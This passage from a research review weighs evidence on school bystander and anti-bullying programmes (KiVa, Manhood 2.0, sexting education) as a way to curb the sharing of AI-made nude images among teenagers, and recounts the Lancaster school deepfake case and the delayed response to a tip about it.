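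The result for online abuse is the most relevant to AI-made images, and it favours job training. The three survey questions covered pressing someone to talk about sex, asking for unwanted sexual acts, and publicly sharing a nude or semi-nude picture, whether or not the target was a partner. Manhood 2.0 probably did not cause more of this abuse, since the rate in its group barely changed while the rate in the job-training group fell. The programme may have made participants more willing to recognise and report such behaviour, or the difference may be due to chance, as the researchers tested many outcomes. Although the course explicitly covered social media, there was no sign that it reduced online abuse.

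Manhood 2.0 strengthened participants' intentions to step in, but they did not report stepping in significantly more often. The middle school athletes stepped in more often, although their intentions did not change. Measuring only intentions would have given the wrong impression of both programmes.

### Why the sports team might matter

The programmes' comparison groups may explain much of the difference in results. The middle school trial compared Coaching Boys Into Men with ordinary coaching, while Manhood 2.0 was compared with a job training course that had its own group leader and 18 hours of contact. Miller and colleagues suggest that the job training may itself have reduced abuse, by easing money worries, raising self-esteem or getting participants to think about respectful behaviour at work. If so, Manhood 2.0 might have reduced abuse compared with no programme.

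The researchers also let people join after they knew which course their neighbourhood would offer. Young men who choose a course on masculinity may differ from those who choose job training. At the start, 64% of the Manhood 2.0 group reported abuse, against 53% of the job-training group.

A team still has practical advantages. Its members already know each other and keep meeting after the talk ends, so a boy who promises to speak up may have to face the same teammates the next day. The coach can return to the subject when something happens. The middle school athletes were also younger than the Manhood 2.0 participants, whose average age was 15.5, and fewer of them had already abused a partner. Because the trials differed in all these ways, we cannot tell from them which difference mattered.

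Only the choice of adult has been tested separately, and the test was weak. Jaime and colleagues randomly assigned one Pittsburgh-area high school to have coaches lead the talks and another to have a male violence-prevention advocate lead them. Results among the 148 athletes did not differ significantly between the two schools. With only one school in each group, the study could not separate the effect of the adult from other differences between the schools, and it was too small to show that the two approaches work equally well. In focus groups, athletes taught by the advocate valued him as an adult who did not judge them, which may matter as much as a coach's authority.

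### Boys who feel accused

Boys may reject a lesson if they think it treats them as suspects. *Postdigital Bystanding* (Ringrose, Ging and colleagues, 2025) examines workshops on sexual violence with nearly 1,200 young people in England, Ireland and Canada. The workshops taught five ways to help as a bystander and included a scenario in which someone shared nudes in a WhatsApp group without consent. At a boys' school in a wealthy part of Hertfordshire, some pupils became defensive. One said, "Feel like attention is on us being bad."

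The bystander role is meant to avoid this by treating boys as people who can help. Some of the Hertfordshire boys liked that idea and connected it with being a gentleman. One wanted the workshop to show "positive masculinity" instead of attacking masculinity as a whole. But the boys had felt accused during a workshop that already taught the bystander role, so calling them bystanders is not enough. Boys also need to hear what they can do before they decide the lesson is about what is wrong with them.

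Even a boy who accepts the role may be afraid to speak up. Another Hertfordshire pupil said that younger boys keep quiet because they don't want to "seem weak" or be called a snitch. A coach could reduce that fear by telling the whole team that he expects players to speak up, so that a boy who does so is following the team's rules.

Other boys never attended the workshop. Only 12 signed up at a fee-paying school in Ireland, where girls said their male classmates thought it was uncool. In Canada, where parents had to give consent, boys made up 34% of those who completed the surveys. But at an Irish comprehensive school that held the workshop in a regular class, nobody opted out and the numbers of boys and girls were even. This is a practical reason to use team practice, which boys already attend, although it misses those who play no sport.

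The approach also depends on the coach. Female teachers at one rural English school told Ringrose and colleagues that two male sports coaches, who had become head teacher and head of discipline, were openly sexist and dismissed complaints of sexual harassment. If men like these gave the talks, boys would probably learn more from their everyday behaviour than from the cards.

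## KiVa and cyberbullying: whether bystander programmes worked on an earlier technology

Many anti-bullying programmes focused on classrooms and playgrounds, but students also began to bully each other by phone and on social media. If those programmes reduced online bullying too, there is more reason to hope that bystander training could limit abuse that uses AI-made images. The best-studied case is KiVa, a Finnish programme that seems to have reduced online and face-to-face bullying by similar amounts among children of about 10 to 12. The results for teenagers are much weaker.

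### How KiVa works

KiVa is short for the Finnish words for "against bullying". Researchers at the University of Turku developed it from 2006 to 2009, and at its peak more than 90% of Finnish schools used it, according to *Facilitators and Barriers to the Sustainability of a School-Based Bullying Prevention Program*. It is based on the theory that children bully partly to gain status, and that onlookers reward them by laughing, joining in or coming to watch. Classmates can therefore make bullying less attractive by refusing to be an audience, without confronting anyone.

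Blueprints' *KiVa Antibullying Program*, an entry in an American registry of prevention programmes, describes a programme with two parts. In the first, which is for all pupils, class teachers give 20 hours of lessons over a school year, with discussions, role-play and short films. The class gradually adopts a set of rules based on these lessons. Younger pupils also practise their responses to bullying in a computer game.

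The second part deals with actual cases. A team of three staff members talks to the victim and to the bullies, then meets them again to check that the bullying has stopped. Meanwhile, the class teacher asks two to four kind, high-status classmates to support the victim. Because schools adopt both parts together, the trials cannot show how much of KiVa's effect comes from bystanders and how much from adults.

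### The original Finnish trial

The first trial, in 2007–08, included 78 schools and about 8,200 students in grades 4 to 6. The researchers randomly assigned half the schools to KiVa. At the end of the year, 8.9% of students in the KiVa schools said they were regularly bullied, compared with 12.7% in the other schools, or 38 fewer per 1,000. In the KiVa schools, 3.1% admitted bullying others, compared with 3.8% in the other schools, or 7 fewer per 1,000.

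Students also named the classmates who bullied, laughed along or defended victims, so the results did not depend only on self-reports. The effect on victimisation was almost twice as large in these peer reports as in the self-reports. Students in KiVa schools encouraged and assisted bullies less. They defended victims more halfway through the year, but that difference had disappeared by the end, as had the gains in empathy and attitudes (*Understanding the situation of bystanders to inform anti-bullying interventions*).

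Coaching Boys Into Men had a similar result in high schools. After a year, athletes still laughed along with abuse less often, but they no longer stepped in more often. Two trials are not enough to establish a pattern, but students may find it easier to stop encouraging abuse than to keep opposing it openly.

The trial has two weaknesses. KiVa's own developers ran it, and seven comparison schools dropped out after the first survey. The researchers filled in the missing answers with statistical estimates, which are reliable only if the schools that left were similar in relevant ways to those that stayed.

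### Whether the effect extended to phones and the internet

*Effects of the KiVa Antibullying Program on Cyberbullying and Cybervictimization Frequency* (Williford, Elledge and colleagues, 2013) analysed online bullying separately. It used data from 18,412 students in the first trial and a second trial the following year, which included grades 8 and 9. The table compares its results with those for bullying in general. An odds ratio below 1 means less bullying in the KiVa schools.

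| Students' own reports | Grades 4–6 | Grades 8–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Being bullied, any form | Lower (odds ratio 0.68) | No significant difference |
| Bullying others, any form | Lower (0.82) | No significant difference |
| Being bullied by phone or online | Lower (0.78 for both age groups combined) | Included in the combined figure |
| Bullying others by phone or online | Lower | No reduction found |

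Blueprints also gives a combined figure of 0.75 for bullying others online. This figure is misleading on its own because Williford and colleagues found a reduction only among students younger than the sample's average age, who were probably mostly in grades 4 to 6. For those children, the effect on online bullying seems about as large as that on bullying in general. This is the clearest evidence in the KiVa trials that a programme can transfer to a new technology.

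Finnish researchers also analysed the first trial by comparing nine forms of bullying, including sexual name-calling and gestures. *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* (Axford, Bjornstad and colleagues, 2020) reports that the benefits extended to all types, including sexual and online bullying. However, the Finnish researchers used 80% confidence intervals because some forms were rare. At that level, about one in five comparisons would appear to show an effect even if KiVa did nothing.

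The surveys ran from 2007 to 2009, before Instagram and Snapchat existed. One asked students whether anyone had bullied them "by cell phone or through the internet", but didn't ask about images. Victims of one form of bullying were often victims of others, so KiVa may have reduced online bullying by stopping conflicts that began in class, rather than by changing what students did when they saw abuse on a screen. If so, it would still help with fake nudes made during an existing conflict, but less with those made out of curiosity.

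### KiVa in other countries

In a trial in 13 Italian schools, bullying and victimisation both fell more with KiVa than without it. But the KiVa group in the middle schools started with more of both, so it had more room to improve. A Welsh trial in 21 primary schools found no significant effect on either.

*A Large-Scale Replication of the Effectiveness of the KiVa Antibullying Program* (Huitsing, Lodder and colleagues, 2020) followed children aged about 7 to 9 in 98 Dutch schools. The results favoured KiVa after one year but were mostly not statistically significant, and the effects became clear only after two years. Green Dot's effect was also delayed.

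The largest trial so far covered 11,111 pupils aged 7 to 11 in 118 primary schools in England and Wales. *The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa)* (Bowes, Babu and colleagues, 2024) found that 17.7% of pupils in KiVa schools were regularly bullied after a year, compared with 20.7% in the other schools. Some of that gap existed before the programme. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.87 (confidence interval 0.78 to 0.97), which means about 22 fewer victims per 1,000 pupils. KiVa cost £20.78 more per pupil than normal practice in the first year and £1.65 in later years, so even this modest benefit may be good value.

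The trial did not find a drop in the number of pupils who bullied others. Bullies may have picked on fewer children, or staff may have ended individual cases without changing how many pupils bullied somebody. Bullying others is also rarer than being bullied, and harder to admit, so a small drop is difficult to detect. In Finland, too, the programme had a smaller effect on bullying others than on being bullied.

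Pupils in the British KiVa schools had more empathy for victims but felt less able to defend them. Bowes and colleagues rightly want this finding replicated before schools rely on it. Bringing in the Bystander may have had a similar side effect, since its students became more aware of the barriers to helping. Lessons can make the risks of stepping in more obvious without making students better at managing them. Bowes and colleagues also published no separate result for cyberbullying, so their trial, the largest of KiVa, cannot confirm the Finnish finding about online abuse.

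### What the pooled reviews found

*A Meta-Analysis of School-Based Bullying Prevention Programs' Effects on Bystander Intervention Behavior* (Polanin, Espelage and Pigott, 2012) combined results from 12 programmes involving 12,874 students. The programmes made students somewhat more likely to step in (standardised mean difference 0.20, confidence interval 0.11 to 0.29), but did not significantly increase empathy for victims. These results do not show whether bullying fell.

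Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues (2026) looked at both KiVa and cyberbullying in *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying*. They reviewed 23 studies of programmes with a bystander component, eight of them about KiVa.

| Outcome | Studies combined | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Being bullied, traditional | 3 | 0.63 (0.40–0.99) |
| Bullying others, traditional | 3 | 0.75 (0.60–0.95) |
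| Bullying others online | 2 | 0.93 (0.61–1.40) |

Bezerra and colleagues found no significant increase in defending, unlike the 2012 review, but those estimates came from only two or three studies each. They rate the evidence on traditional bullying as "high" certainty, which seems too generous. The estimated effect on victimisation could be anything from a 60% reduction to almost none. The estimate also leaves out the large British trial, which followed more pupils than the three included studies combined and found a much smaller effect.

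Reviews of anti-bullying programmes in general report smaller effects. *Evaluating the effectiveness of school-bullying prevention programs*, based on 100 evaluations, estimates that programmes reduce perpetration by 19–20% and victimisation by 15–16%. A school can more plausibly expect reductions of this size than the 37% fall in victimisation implied by a risk ratio of 0.63.

The result for online bullying is inconclusive. It comes from two studies, one of which was the Finnish analysis. The other tested Friendly ATTAC, a computer game meant to teach young teenagers to help victims of cyberbullying, and found no significant reduction. Two studies with such a wide interval cannot show that bystander programmes fail online, but they provide little evidence that the programmes work.

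### Programmes for online abuse compared with general ones

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration* (Polanin, Espelage and Grotpeter, 2020) is the broadest review of cyberbullying. Across all school programmes that measured it, cyberbullying perpetration fell by 0.19 standard deviations and victimisation by 0.13. The review advises schools to use programmes that specifically address cyberbullying because it concludes that the benefits of general programmes do not carry over, but its figures do not support such a firm conclusion. In the table, a negative number means less bullying.

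| Outcome | Programmes classed as targeting cyberbullying | Other programmes | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying committed | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.61 |
| Cyberbullying suffered | −0.15 | −0.11 | 0.62 |
| Traditional bullying committed | −0.26 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Traditional bullying suffered | −0.25 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

For cyberbullying, the effect was statistically significant in the first group of programmes but not in the second. However, the gap between the two groups in perpetration was 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.10, so chance could easily explain it.

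The bottom rows of the table show an even stranger result. Programmes in the cyberbullying group reduced traditional bullying, while the others had almost no effect on it. One reason may be that Polanin and colleagues counted the Finnish KiVa studies and an evaluation of the Olweus programme as targeting cyberbullying, although KiVa and Olweus are two of the best-known general anti-bullying programmes. The comparison therefore cannot show whether a school needs a programme written for online abuse.

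One trial suggests that a general anti-bullying programme can also reduce cyberbullying. Researchers randomly assigned 18 schools to the programme, ViSC, or to a comparison group. *Prevention of cyberbullying and cyber Victimization* reports that among 2,042 students in grades 5 to 7, ViSC reduced cyberbullying by 0.39 standard deviations and cybervictimisation by 0.29. The analysis accounted for traditional bullying, so the online benefit was probably more than a by-product of less bullying in class.

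Covering online abuse explicitly does not guarantee a stronger effect on it, either. Prev@cib, a programme developed in Spain, addressed both traditional bullying and cyberbullying but had a smaller effect on cyberbullying (*Effects of Intervention Program Prev@cib on Traditional Bullying and Cyberbullying*). There is also no firm evidence that cyberbullying programmes make students more willing to step in online. American Institutes for Research's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying Perpetration*, a page about the same research project, gives an average effect of 0.29, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.61, which includes zero.

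Programmes designed to prevent online abuse may be slightly better than general ones, but nobody has shown this convincingly. A school with an effective general programme has more reason to add material about online abuse than to replace it.

### Dating Matters: a second test of spillover

Dating Matters, a programme from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is mainly about violence between dating partners. It includes lessons in grades 6 to 8, training for parents and teachers, and work by local health departments. The lessons teach students to manage their emotions and treat others with respect, which could also reduce bullying.

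*Middle School Effects of the Dating Matters® Comprehensive Teen Dating Violence Prevention* (Vivolo-Kantor, Niolon and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 3,301 students at 46 schools in urban areas with high crime and poverty. The comparison schools taught Safe Dates, an established programme against dating violence, but only in grade 8, so the trial measures the benefit of a larger programme over a smaller one.

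Students in the Dating Matters schools scored 11% lower on bullying others in person, but they were bullied just as much. Girls in these schools also scored 9% lower on cyberbullying others and 10% lower on being cyberbullied, while boys showed no significant effect on either. These percentages compare average scores, not the number of students involved.

The differences were also small in absolute terms. Averaged over boys and girls, cyberbullying perpetration was 0.42 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100. On average, 43% of the data in each survey was missing because students had joined or left the study, so the researchers estimated it. They measured cyberbullying with only two questions about doing it and two about experiencing it, which covered things such as rumours and threatening comments.

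The trial gives some evidence that lessons about one kind of abuse can reduce another, including abuse online. But it is a poor basis for predicting what boys would do with nudify tools, since even their ordinary cyberbullying did not fall.

### Whether the programmes work on teenagers

The age difference in the KiVa results makes them harder to apply to AI-made sexual images, because surveys of those images mostly concern teenagers. In *Declines in efficacy of anti-bullying programs among older adolescents*, Yeager, Fong and colleagues discuss three reasons why programmes might stop working as students get older: bullying takes different forms, it has different causes, and general methods of changing behaviour become less effective. A teacher can see a ten-year-old push someone but may never hear about a rumour in a private chat. Teenagers may also bully more for popularity, and resent adults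 who tell them how to behave.

The results of KiVa's national rollout fit this argument. The study compared students in 888 schools with those who had been in the same grade a year earlier, before the programme began. Overall, victimisation was 15% lower and bullying 14% lower. The effects were largest in grade 4 and were not statistically significant for victimisation in grades 7 and 8 or for bullying in grades 7 to 9. The study had no separate comparison group, so it cannot rule out other causes of the overall fall, but those would not obviously explain why the fall was concentrated among younger children.

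The randomised trial in grades 8 and 9 is stronger evidence. It covered 11,070 students, and teachers reported delivering an average of nine of the ten lessons, so skipped lessons probably do not explain the weak results. Students' own reports of bullying and victimisation did not improve. According to their classmates, students assisted bullies less and boys encouraged bullies less, but students also defended victims less, which is the opposite of what KiVa intends. Blueprints certifies the programme only for grades 2 to 6.

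Hensums, de Mooij and colleagues (2022), in *What Works for Whom in School-Based Anti-bullying Interventions?*, pooled the individual answers of 39,793 students from ten studies. Among children under 12, the odds of bullying others were 29% lower with a programme (odds ratio 0.71). The estimated odds ratio for older students was 1.43 times as high, which works out to about 1.01, or almost no effect. For being bullied, the odds ratios were 0.74 for younger students and 0.88 for older ones, and the age difference narrowly missed statistical significance. KiVa supplied a large share of the data, so these figures are not fully independent of the Finnish results.

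The main counter-evidence is a 2012 review by Polanin, Espelage and Pigott, which found that programmes increased bystander intervention by 0.43 standard deviations in high schools, compared with 0.14 in younger grades. If that is right, teenagers do respond to bystander training, perhaps more than children do. However, the high school figure can only come from a few of the 12 programmes, and it may be higher because those programmes were better, not because older students respond more. Abuse also may not fall even if bystanders intervene more often.

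Green Dot is a more convincing counterexample, because it reduced reported sexual violence in high schools. Unlike KiVa, it was run by outside educators, concentrated on influential students and let them choose how to act, all of which might suit teenagers. Hensums and colleagues similarly suggest giving adolescents positive ways to gain popularity, in a tone that respects their independence. These differences could plausibly explain why Green Dot worked in high schools and KiVa mostly did not, but no trial has yet compared the two approaches among students of the same age.

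## Sexting education and the forwarding of private images

Sexting education deals directly with sexual pictures, which KiVa's surveys did not ask about. Sexting means sending, receiving or forwarding sexual messages, pictures or videos by phone or online. School campaigns have mostly warned students not to take such pictures, and there is little good evidence on whether lessons change what classmates do once they have a copy.

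### Three different acts

A lesson on sexting may cover three very different acts. A student may willingly send a picture of herself to someone she trusts. She may send one because a partner keeps asking or threatens her. Or someone may forward her picture without her consent. Only forwarding resembles the spread of an AI-made image, because people other than the target decide who sees it.

Researchers have often failed to distinguish sending sexual images from forwarding them, or have left forwarding out. Ojeda and Del Rey (2021), in *Lines of Action for Sexting Prevention and Intervention*, reviewed 91 articles on how to respond to sexting among young people. Of the 74 that defined sexting, 29 counted only sending, and 12 covered sending, receiving and forwarding.

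Yet forwarding is nearly as common as sending. Ojeda and Del Rey cite a meta-analysis in which, on average, 14.8% of adolescents had sent sexual content and 12.0% had forwarded someone else's without consent. In *Sexting in adolescents*, a survey of 3,314 Spanish pupils aged 12 to 16, forwarding was more common than sending. Thorn's figure for passing on nudes is much lower, at 3%, perhaps because its survey included children as young as nine and asked only about nudes.

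The same students may both send sexts and forward them. *A Latent Profile Analysis of the Consensual and Non-Consensual Sexting Experiences* found that most Canadian adolescents had little or no involvement in sexting, while about a fifth sent, received and distributed sexts in ways associated with more harm. A school can still teach about sending and forwarding separately, but it should not assume that different students do each.

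### What students think their friends do and expect

A study of 690 Americans aged 15 to 18, summarised by the anti-pornography group Culture Reframed, found that those who thought their close friends often sexted and approved of it were more likely to send, receive and ask for sexts. Pornography use was even more strongly associated with all three behaviours, which do not include forwarding private images.

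A Canadian study by the media literacy organisation MediaSmarts and the University of Toronto did ask about forwarding. MediaSmarts' *Social norms, peer pressure and reciprocity* reports that young people who thought sharing was common were somewhat more likely to share sexts they had received. The association was much stronger for those who thought their friends would expect them to share, and strongest for those who expected their friends to share sexts with them.

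None of this shows that friends cause the behaviour. Students may choose friends who act as they do, and someone who forwards pictures may assume that everybody else does too. The pattern could also arise because some students receive more pictures and so have more chances to forward one. Suppose every student has a 10% chance of forwarding each picture he receives, whatever his friends think. A student who receives one picture a year has a 10% chance of forwarding something, while a student who receives five has a 41% chance. The second student probably has more friends who sext, so a survey would link forwarding to friends' behaviour even if their opinions had no effect. This might explain part of the Canadian result, since students who expect friends to share pictures with them probably receive more.

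Casas, Ojeda and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,431 Spanish adolescents twice, four months apart. Forwarding was associated with seeing sexting as normal among boys and with gossip among girls. Surveying the same students twice can show whether these came before the forwarding, but a boy's friends, his age or the pictures he receives could influence both his views and his behaviour. To establish a cause, researchers would need to correct what randomly chosen groups of students believe about their peers and then measure forwarding.

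Until someone does that, the Canadian result is a reasonable guide to what a norm campaign should try first. If a school's own survey shows that most students would not want to receive a forwarded picture, telling them so may matter more than telling them that few of their classmates forward pictures.

### Programmes and their evaluations

Only six of the articles in Ojeda and Del Rey's review, which covered work up to September 2018, described a specific programme. Three of these programmes had no reported evaluation: a Czech project that trained students to teach their peers, an Italian theatre project, and a plan for schools with three levels of support. Researchers asked students for their opinions of a fourth, a one-hour talk by a Spanish police officer. For a course on sextortion (threatening to publish someone's sexual pictures), they measured knowledge and satisfaction. Only the sixth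 programme, a set of school assemblies on the risks of sexting, had results for behaviour.

Two controlled evaluations outside that group add some evidence. *‘Asegúrate’ Program* (Del Rey, Mora-Merchán and colleagues, 2018) tested lessons that Spanish teachers gave on cyberbullying, sexting and heavy internet use. *School prevention of non-consensual sexting among middle adolescents* (Touloupis, 2024) tested a Greek programme specifically on sexting without consent.

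| Programme | Students | Comparison | Sexting outcome | Result | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School assemblies | High school students | Earlier survey | Sending, receiving, forwarding | Only forwarding changed | Four years later |
| Asegúrate | 479, aged 12–18 | Two schools without the programme | Sending to and receiving from a partner | Fell with the programme, rose without it | At least three months after the start |
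| Greek programme | 280, average age 15 | 149 students without the programme | Sending, receiving and forwarding to embarrass someone | Forwarding score fell from 1.31 to 1.04; comparison group went from 1.14 to 1.16 | Six months after the end |

Two of these eight programmes have results for forwarding. Asegúrate has results only for sexting between partners, the sextortion course only for knowledge and satisfaction, and the police talk only for opinions.

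The assemblies were meant to teach the risks of sexting, but four years later students were exchanging explicit pictures about as much as before, and only forwarding had changed significantly. Ojeda and Del Rey read this as a sign that the assemblies reduced forwarding. They may be right, but they describe no comparison school and do not give the size of the change. Over four years, most of a high school's students are replaced, and phones, apps and laws change, all of which could also have affected forwarding.

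The theory behind Asegúrate is more relevant here than its results. Its designers drew on the idea that teenagers behave online as they think their group expects, and the lessons had students compare those expectations with what really happens. Five schools chose to teach at least four of the programme's modules, and two did not teach it. The schools were not assigned at random, so the five may have had keener teachers or other projects under way.

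The statistical tests also do not compare the two groups directly. Del Rey and colleagues tested within each group whether a student's first answer predicted the second. It did in the comparison schools but not, at the usual threshold, in the programme schools, and they took this as evidence of change. But the test would give the same result if equal numbers of students started and stopped sexting, which would leave the overall rate unchanged. The researchers also report that sexting fell by almost half among programme students who had been bullying others online, but that subgroup had about 30 students and the comparison subgroup had 12. A later, larger evaluation, *Asegúrate* (Del Rey, Ortega Ruiz and Casas, 2019), covered 4,779 students but was about cyberbullying.

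The two sexting questions asked whether students had sent explicit material to a boyfriend or girlfriend, or received it from one. Even a perfect trial using these questions could not show whether students forwarded images less often. A lower score could just mean that fewer couples exchanged pictures by choice.

The Greek evaluation measured the relevant behavior, forwarding sexual pictures to embarrass someone. Teachers gave eight hours of lessons over four weeks, including a video about someone who spreads pictures of a half-dressed girl, and discussed consent, stereotypes and the law. Each class also drew up rules. Students then reported how often they had forwarded pictures in this way in the past year, on a scale where zero meant never.

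The result is much weaker than it looks. The programme group started with a higher forwarding score, so its score had more room to fall. Six months after the lessons, the two groups differed by 0.12 points (about 0.11 standard deviations), a gap that chance could easily explain. Touloupis does not describe a random draw. He reports that the programme accounted for about 40% of the variation in forwarding, but the test statistic printed beside that figure implies about 4%.

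The scores are also hard to believe. The comparison group started with an average of 1.14 and a standard deviation of 0.55. If zero meant never, at least four in five of these students must have forwarded something in the past year to embarrass someone. The meta-analysis found an average of 12% for all forwarding without consent. Either the scale worked differently from its description or some of the figures are wrong.

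Forwarding fell less than sending or receiving. Touloupis suggests this was partly because the video concentrated on the person who spreads the picture and on the target. If so, a programme meant to stop forwarding should also show a third person, who receives the picture and has to decide what to do with it. But the data have problems, so this idea still needs to be tested.

### The dispute over warning the sender

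Parents and teachers commonly tell teenagers never to send nude pictures. Critics object that this advice is aimed at the wrong person. If a boy forwards his girlfriend's picture to the football team and the lesson his classmates remember is that she should never have taken it, they have learned to blame her for what he did.

Some evidence suggests that students already think this way. *Understanding and Combatting Youth Experiences of Image-Based Sexual Harassment and Abuse*, a British study published by the school leaders' association ASCL, found that boys gained status by sharing girls' pictures, while girls were shamed and blamed when others shared theirs. Refusing to sext does not protect a girl's reputation either. MediaSmarts' *Gender differences* quotes research in which classmates called girls who did not sext "prude" or "stuck up".

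*Bystander Intervention in Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (Kromann and Flynn, 2025), a review of 17 studies, found that bystanders were less likely to step in for a female victim they saw as sexually assertive. A lesson that encourages students to blame the victim could therefore make them less likely to help her.

Critics also say that adults exaggerate the danger. NetFamilyNews describes an older survey of 617 American 18-year-olds, in which 74% of those who had sexted said that, as far as they knew, only the intended recipient had seen the picture. Elizabeth Englander, the psychologist who ran the survey, found the risk highest for those who had sent pictures under pressure. Teenagers who hear that every picture gets out, and then see that most do not, may stop believing the rest of the lesson.

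But this figure can also support teaching about risk. About a quarter knew or suspected that someone else had seen their picture, and some of the 74% may have been wrong. A teenager deciding whether to send a picture would reasonably want to know that. Teaching about risk does not require blaming anyone, just as advice to lock a bicycle does not excuse the thief. About a third of the articles in Ojeda and Del Rey's review recommended teaching the risks and consequences of sexting, while 19% advised against scare tactics and 12% against messages of abstinence. These recommendations are compatible, but they are mostly the opinions of researchers who had not evaluated a programme.

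*The protective role of parent-child communication* (2026), which grouped adolescents by their attitudes, comes closest to providing evidence for the defenders. The largest group, those who did not sext, blamed victims less and took the harm more seriously. The study suggests that they may have absorbed adults' warnings about nude pictures. If such warnings generally taught students to blame victims, one would expect this group to blame them more. However, these students scored higher on a measure of giving socially approved answers, so some may have hidden their real views. The study also did not assign anyone to hear a warning, so it cannot show that warnings caused these attitudes.

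Abstinence messages may plausibly teach students to blame the target, but this is unproven. None of these studies gave one group of students a warning and a similar group a lesson on consent, then compared how much each group blamed a target. The stronger objection is that abstinence messages don't tell students what to do when they receive a picture. A school can warn students that pictures sometimes get out and still spend most of the lesson on the people who spread them.

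### What students do when a picture reaches them

*Understanding Bystander's Response and Intentions in Non-Consensual Sexting* (Villa-Henao, Ojeda and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study of this question, surveyed 2,539 Spanish students aged 11 to 18. Students rated how often they responded in different ways, from 0 for never to 4 for always. Defending the target, for example by reporting the picture or encouraging her to tell an adult, averaged 2.20. Doing nothing averaged 1.32, and laughing along or encouraging the person who shared it averaged 0.20.

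These scores probably overstate how helpful students are. The survey asked how they had responded "or do you think you would have responded", so it mixed real behaviour with good intentions. Kromann and Flynn found that most bystanders recognise the abuse as wrong and many say they would step in, but they often do nothing when it happens. In *Image-based abuse*, a survey of 245 Australian adults, few of those who had witnessed such abuse acted. The ASCL study found that young people hardly ever reported it to their parents, schools or social media platforms.

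The two main reasons Kromann and Flynn give for inaction are fear of social or physical retaliation and not knowing what to do. These match the last two steps of the bystander model, so a lesson that only persuades students that forwarding is wrong would not address what stops most of them from acting.

Expecting support seems to matter more than believing that friends disapprove of risky online behaviour. In the Spanish survey, students defended targets more if they thought people important to them would support them for helping. The standardised coefficient was 0.38, so a student one standard deviation higher on that belief scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on defending. For friends' approval of risky online behaviour, the coefficient was only −0.08. Both questions were about online behaviour in general, not forwarding nudes in particular.

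The same survey found a larger coefficient, 0.61, between "descriptive norms" and encouraging the abuse. Villa-Henao and colleagues measured these norms by asking whether students had themselves forwarded pictures or had their own forwarded, so the coefficient mostly shows that students already involved in forwarding also encourage others. It is weak evidence that students copy what they think is common among their classmates.

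The survey would also probably class a student who deletes the picture and tells nobody as passive, along with one who keeps it and does nothing. Future surveys should count deletion separately, because it prevents that copy from being shared again.

Students who forward pictures do so for social reasons. English teenagers interviewed for *Young Love "Locked Down"* said people leaked images to be funny, to show off or to get revenge. In *Preventing the Next Sext*, Ingram (2023) describes pictures as "social currency" that students trade for status, and cites Danish researchers who call them "visual gossip".

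Ingram also tested whether forwarding depends on how close a student feels to other people. She used social discounting, the tendency to give up less for people who feel more distant. The remaining value of a reward is usually modeled as v = V/(1 + sN), where V is its full value, N is the other person's social distance, and s is how steeply someone discounts distance. In a hypothetical example with s = 0.05, a reward worth 100 keeps a value of 80 for a close friend at distance 5, but only about 18 for an acquaintance at distance 90. Among 213 students at a Chicago-area high school, discounting based on how much they liked their peers predicted past forwarding better than chance. Results for discounting based on popularity were mixed.

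Loyalty may therefore protect some targets much better than others. In *Sexual Boundary Violations via Digital Media Among Students*, a German boy said that someone who gets a picture from his girlfriend should "be a gentleman" and not forward it, but he only hoped this would still hold after a breakup. Such a norm doesn't protect a girl the boys barely know, though they could still make a fake of her.

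### When the target never took a picture

Advice about sending nude images doesn't protect students from AI-made ones, because the target need not have sent anything. The advice could even harm her if it leads classmates to conclude that a girl who appears naked in a picture must have sent one.

Advice for people who receive a nude image applies whether the picture is real or fake. Netsafe's *If you've been sent a non-consensual nude*, guidance from a New Zealand online safety organisation, tells people first to delete the image immediately, which they can do without knowing how it was made. A student can also write down who sent it and when, without keeping or copying the picture, so that she can still give those details to the target or an adult.

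## When students report: two school deepfake cases and the record of tip lines

A student who gives those details to an adult has completed the last step of the bystander model, but the outcome depends on what the adult does. In two well-documented American cases, students reported AI-made sexual images early, and the adults who heard about them did not stop the abuse. Tip line records are mostly counts of reports, so they can't show how often a report protects anyone.

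### Lancaster: a tip in November, the police in May

In 2023, two 14-year-old boys at Lancaster Country Day School, a private school in Pennsylvania, used AI to make nude images of girls they knew. They took the girls' faces from school photos, yearbooks, Instagram, TikTok and FaceTime chats, according to an Associated Press report on their sentencing, *Two private school boys get probation for using AI* (Scolforo, 2026). The boys shared the images with each other on Discord, a messaging platform, where their classmates could not see them.

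That changed in November 2023, when one of the boys sent an image to a different chat room that included other students, apparently by mistake. The same month, someone contacted Safe2Say Something, an anonymous school safety tip line run by the state attorney general's office. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Two Lancaster students were charged with 59 counts of sexual abuse* (2024) gives the district attorney's account, which does not identify the tipster. A student in the chat room seems the most likely source, but nobody has confirmed this.

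The tip reached the school. Its head at the time later told police that the suspect had denied the allegation, according to an affidavit quoted in *A teen boy has been removed from school* (Scolforo, 2024). The school did not contact the police, and the boys went on making images until May 2024. That month a mother picked up her daughter from school and found her crying. The girl said there were naked pictures of her at the school. The mother warned the principal that she would call the police if the school did not, and parents finally called them.

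Police found 347 images and videos. By December 2024 they had identified 60 victims, 48 of them students at the school and all but one under 18. These totals cover the whole period, so they don't show how many girls the boys first targeted after the tip. One mother told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the school's inaction had enabled the creation of hundreds of images. She may be right, but the published figures can't confirm it. The abuse did continue for about six months after someone reported it.

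The consequences came slowly. Police seized one boy's phone in August 2024. In November most of the high school's students walked out in protest, and the head and the board president left soon afterwards. Prosecutors charged both boys in December. In March 2026 the boys admitted 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children, along with conspiracy and a lesser offence. A judge gave each boy six months of juvenile probation and 60 hours of community service, and ordered each to pay $12,000 towards the victims' counselling, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *2 Teens in Lancaster Co. Juvenile Court Ordered to Serve Probation*.

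Teenagers usually tell friends before adults. In this case, girls confided in a friend about the images before they knew that he had helped to make them. At the sentencing hearing, one young woman accused him of "fake empathy".

### Who should have acted on the tip

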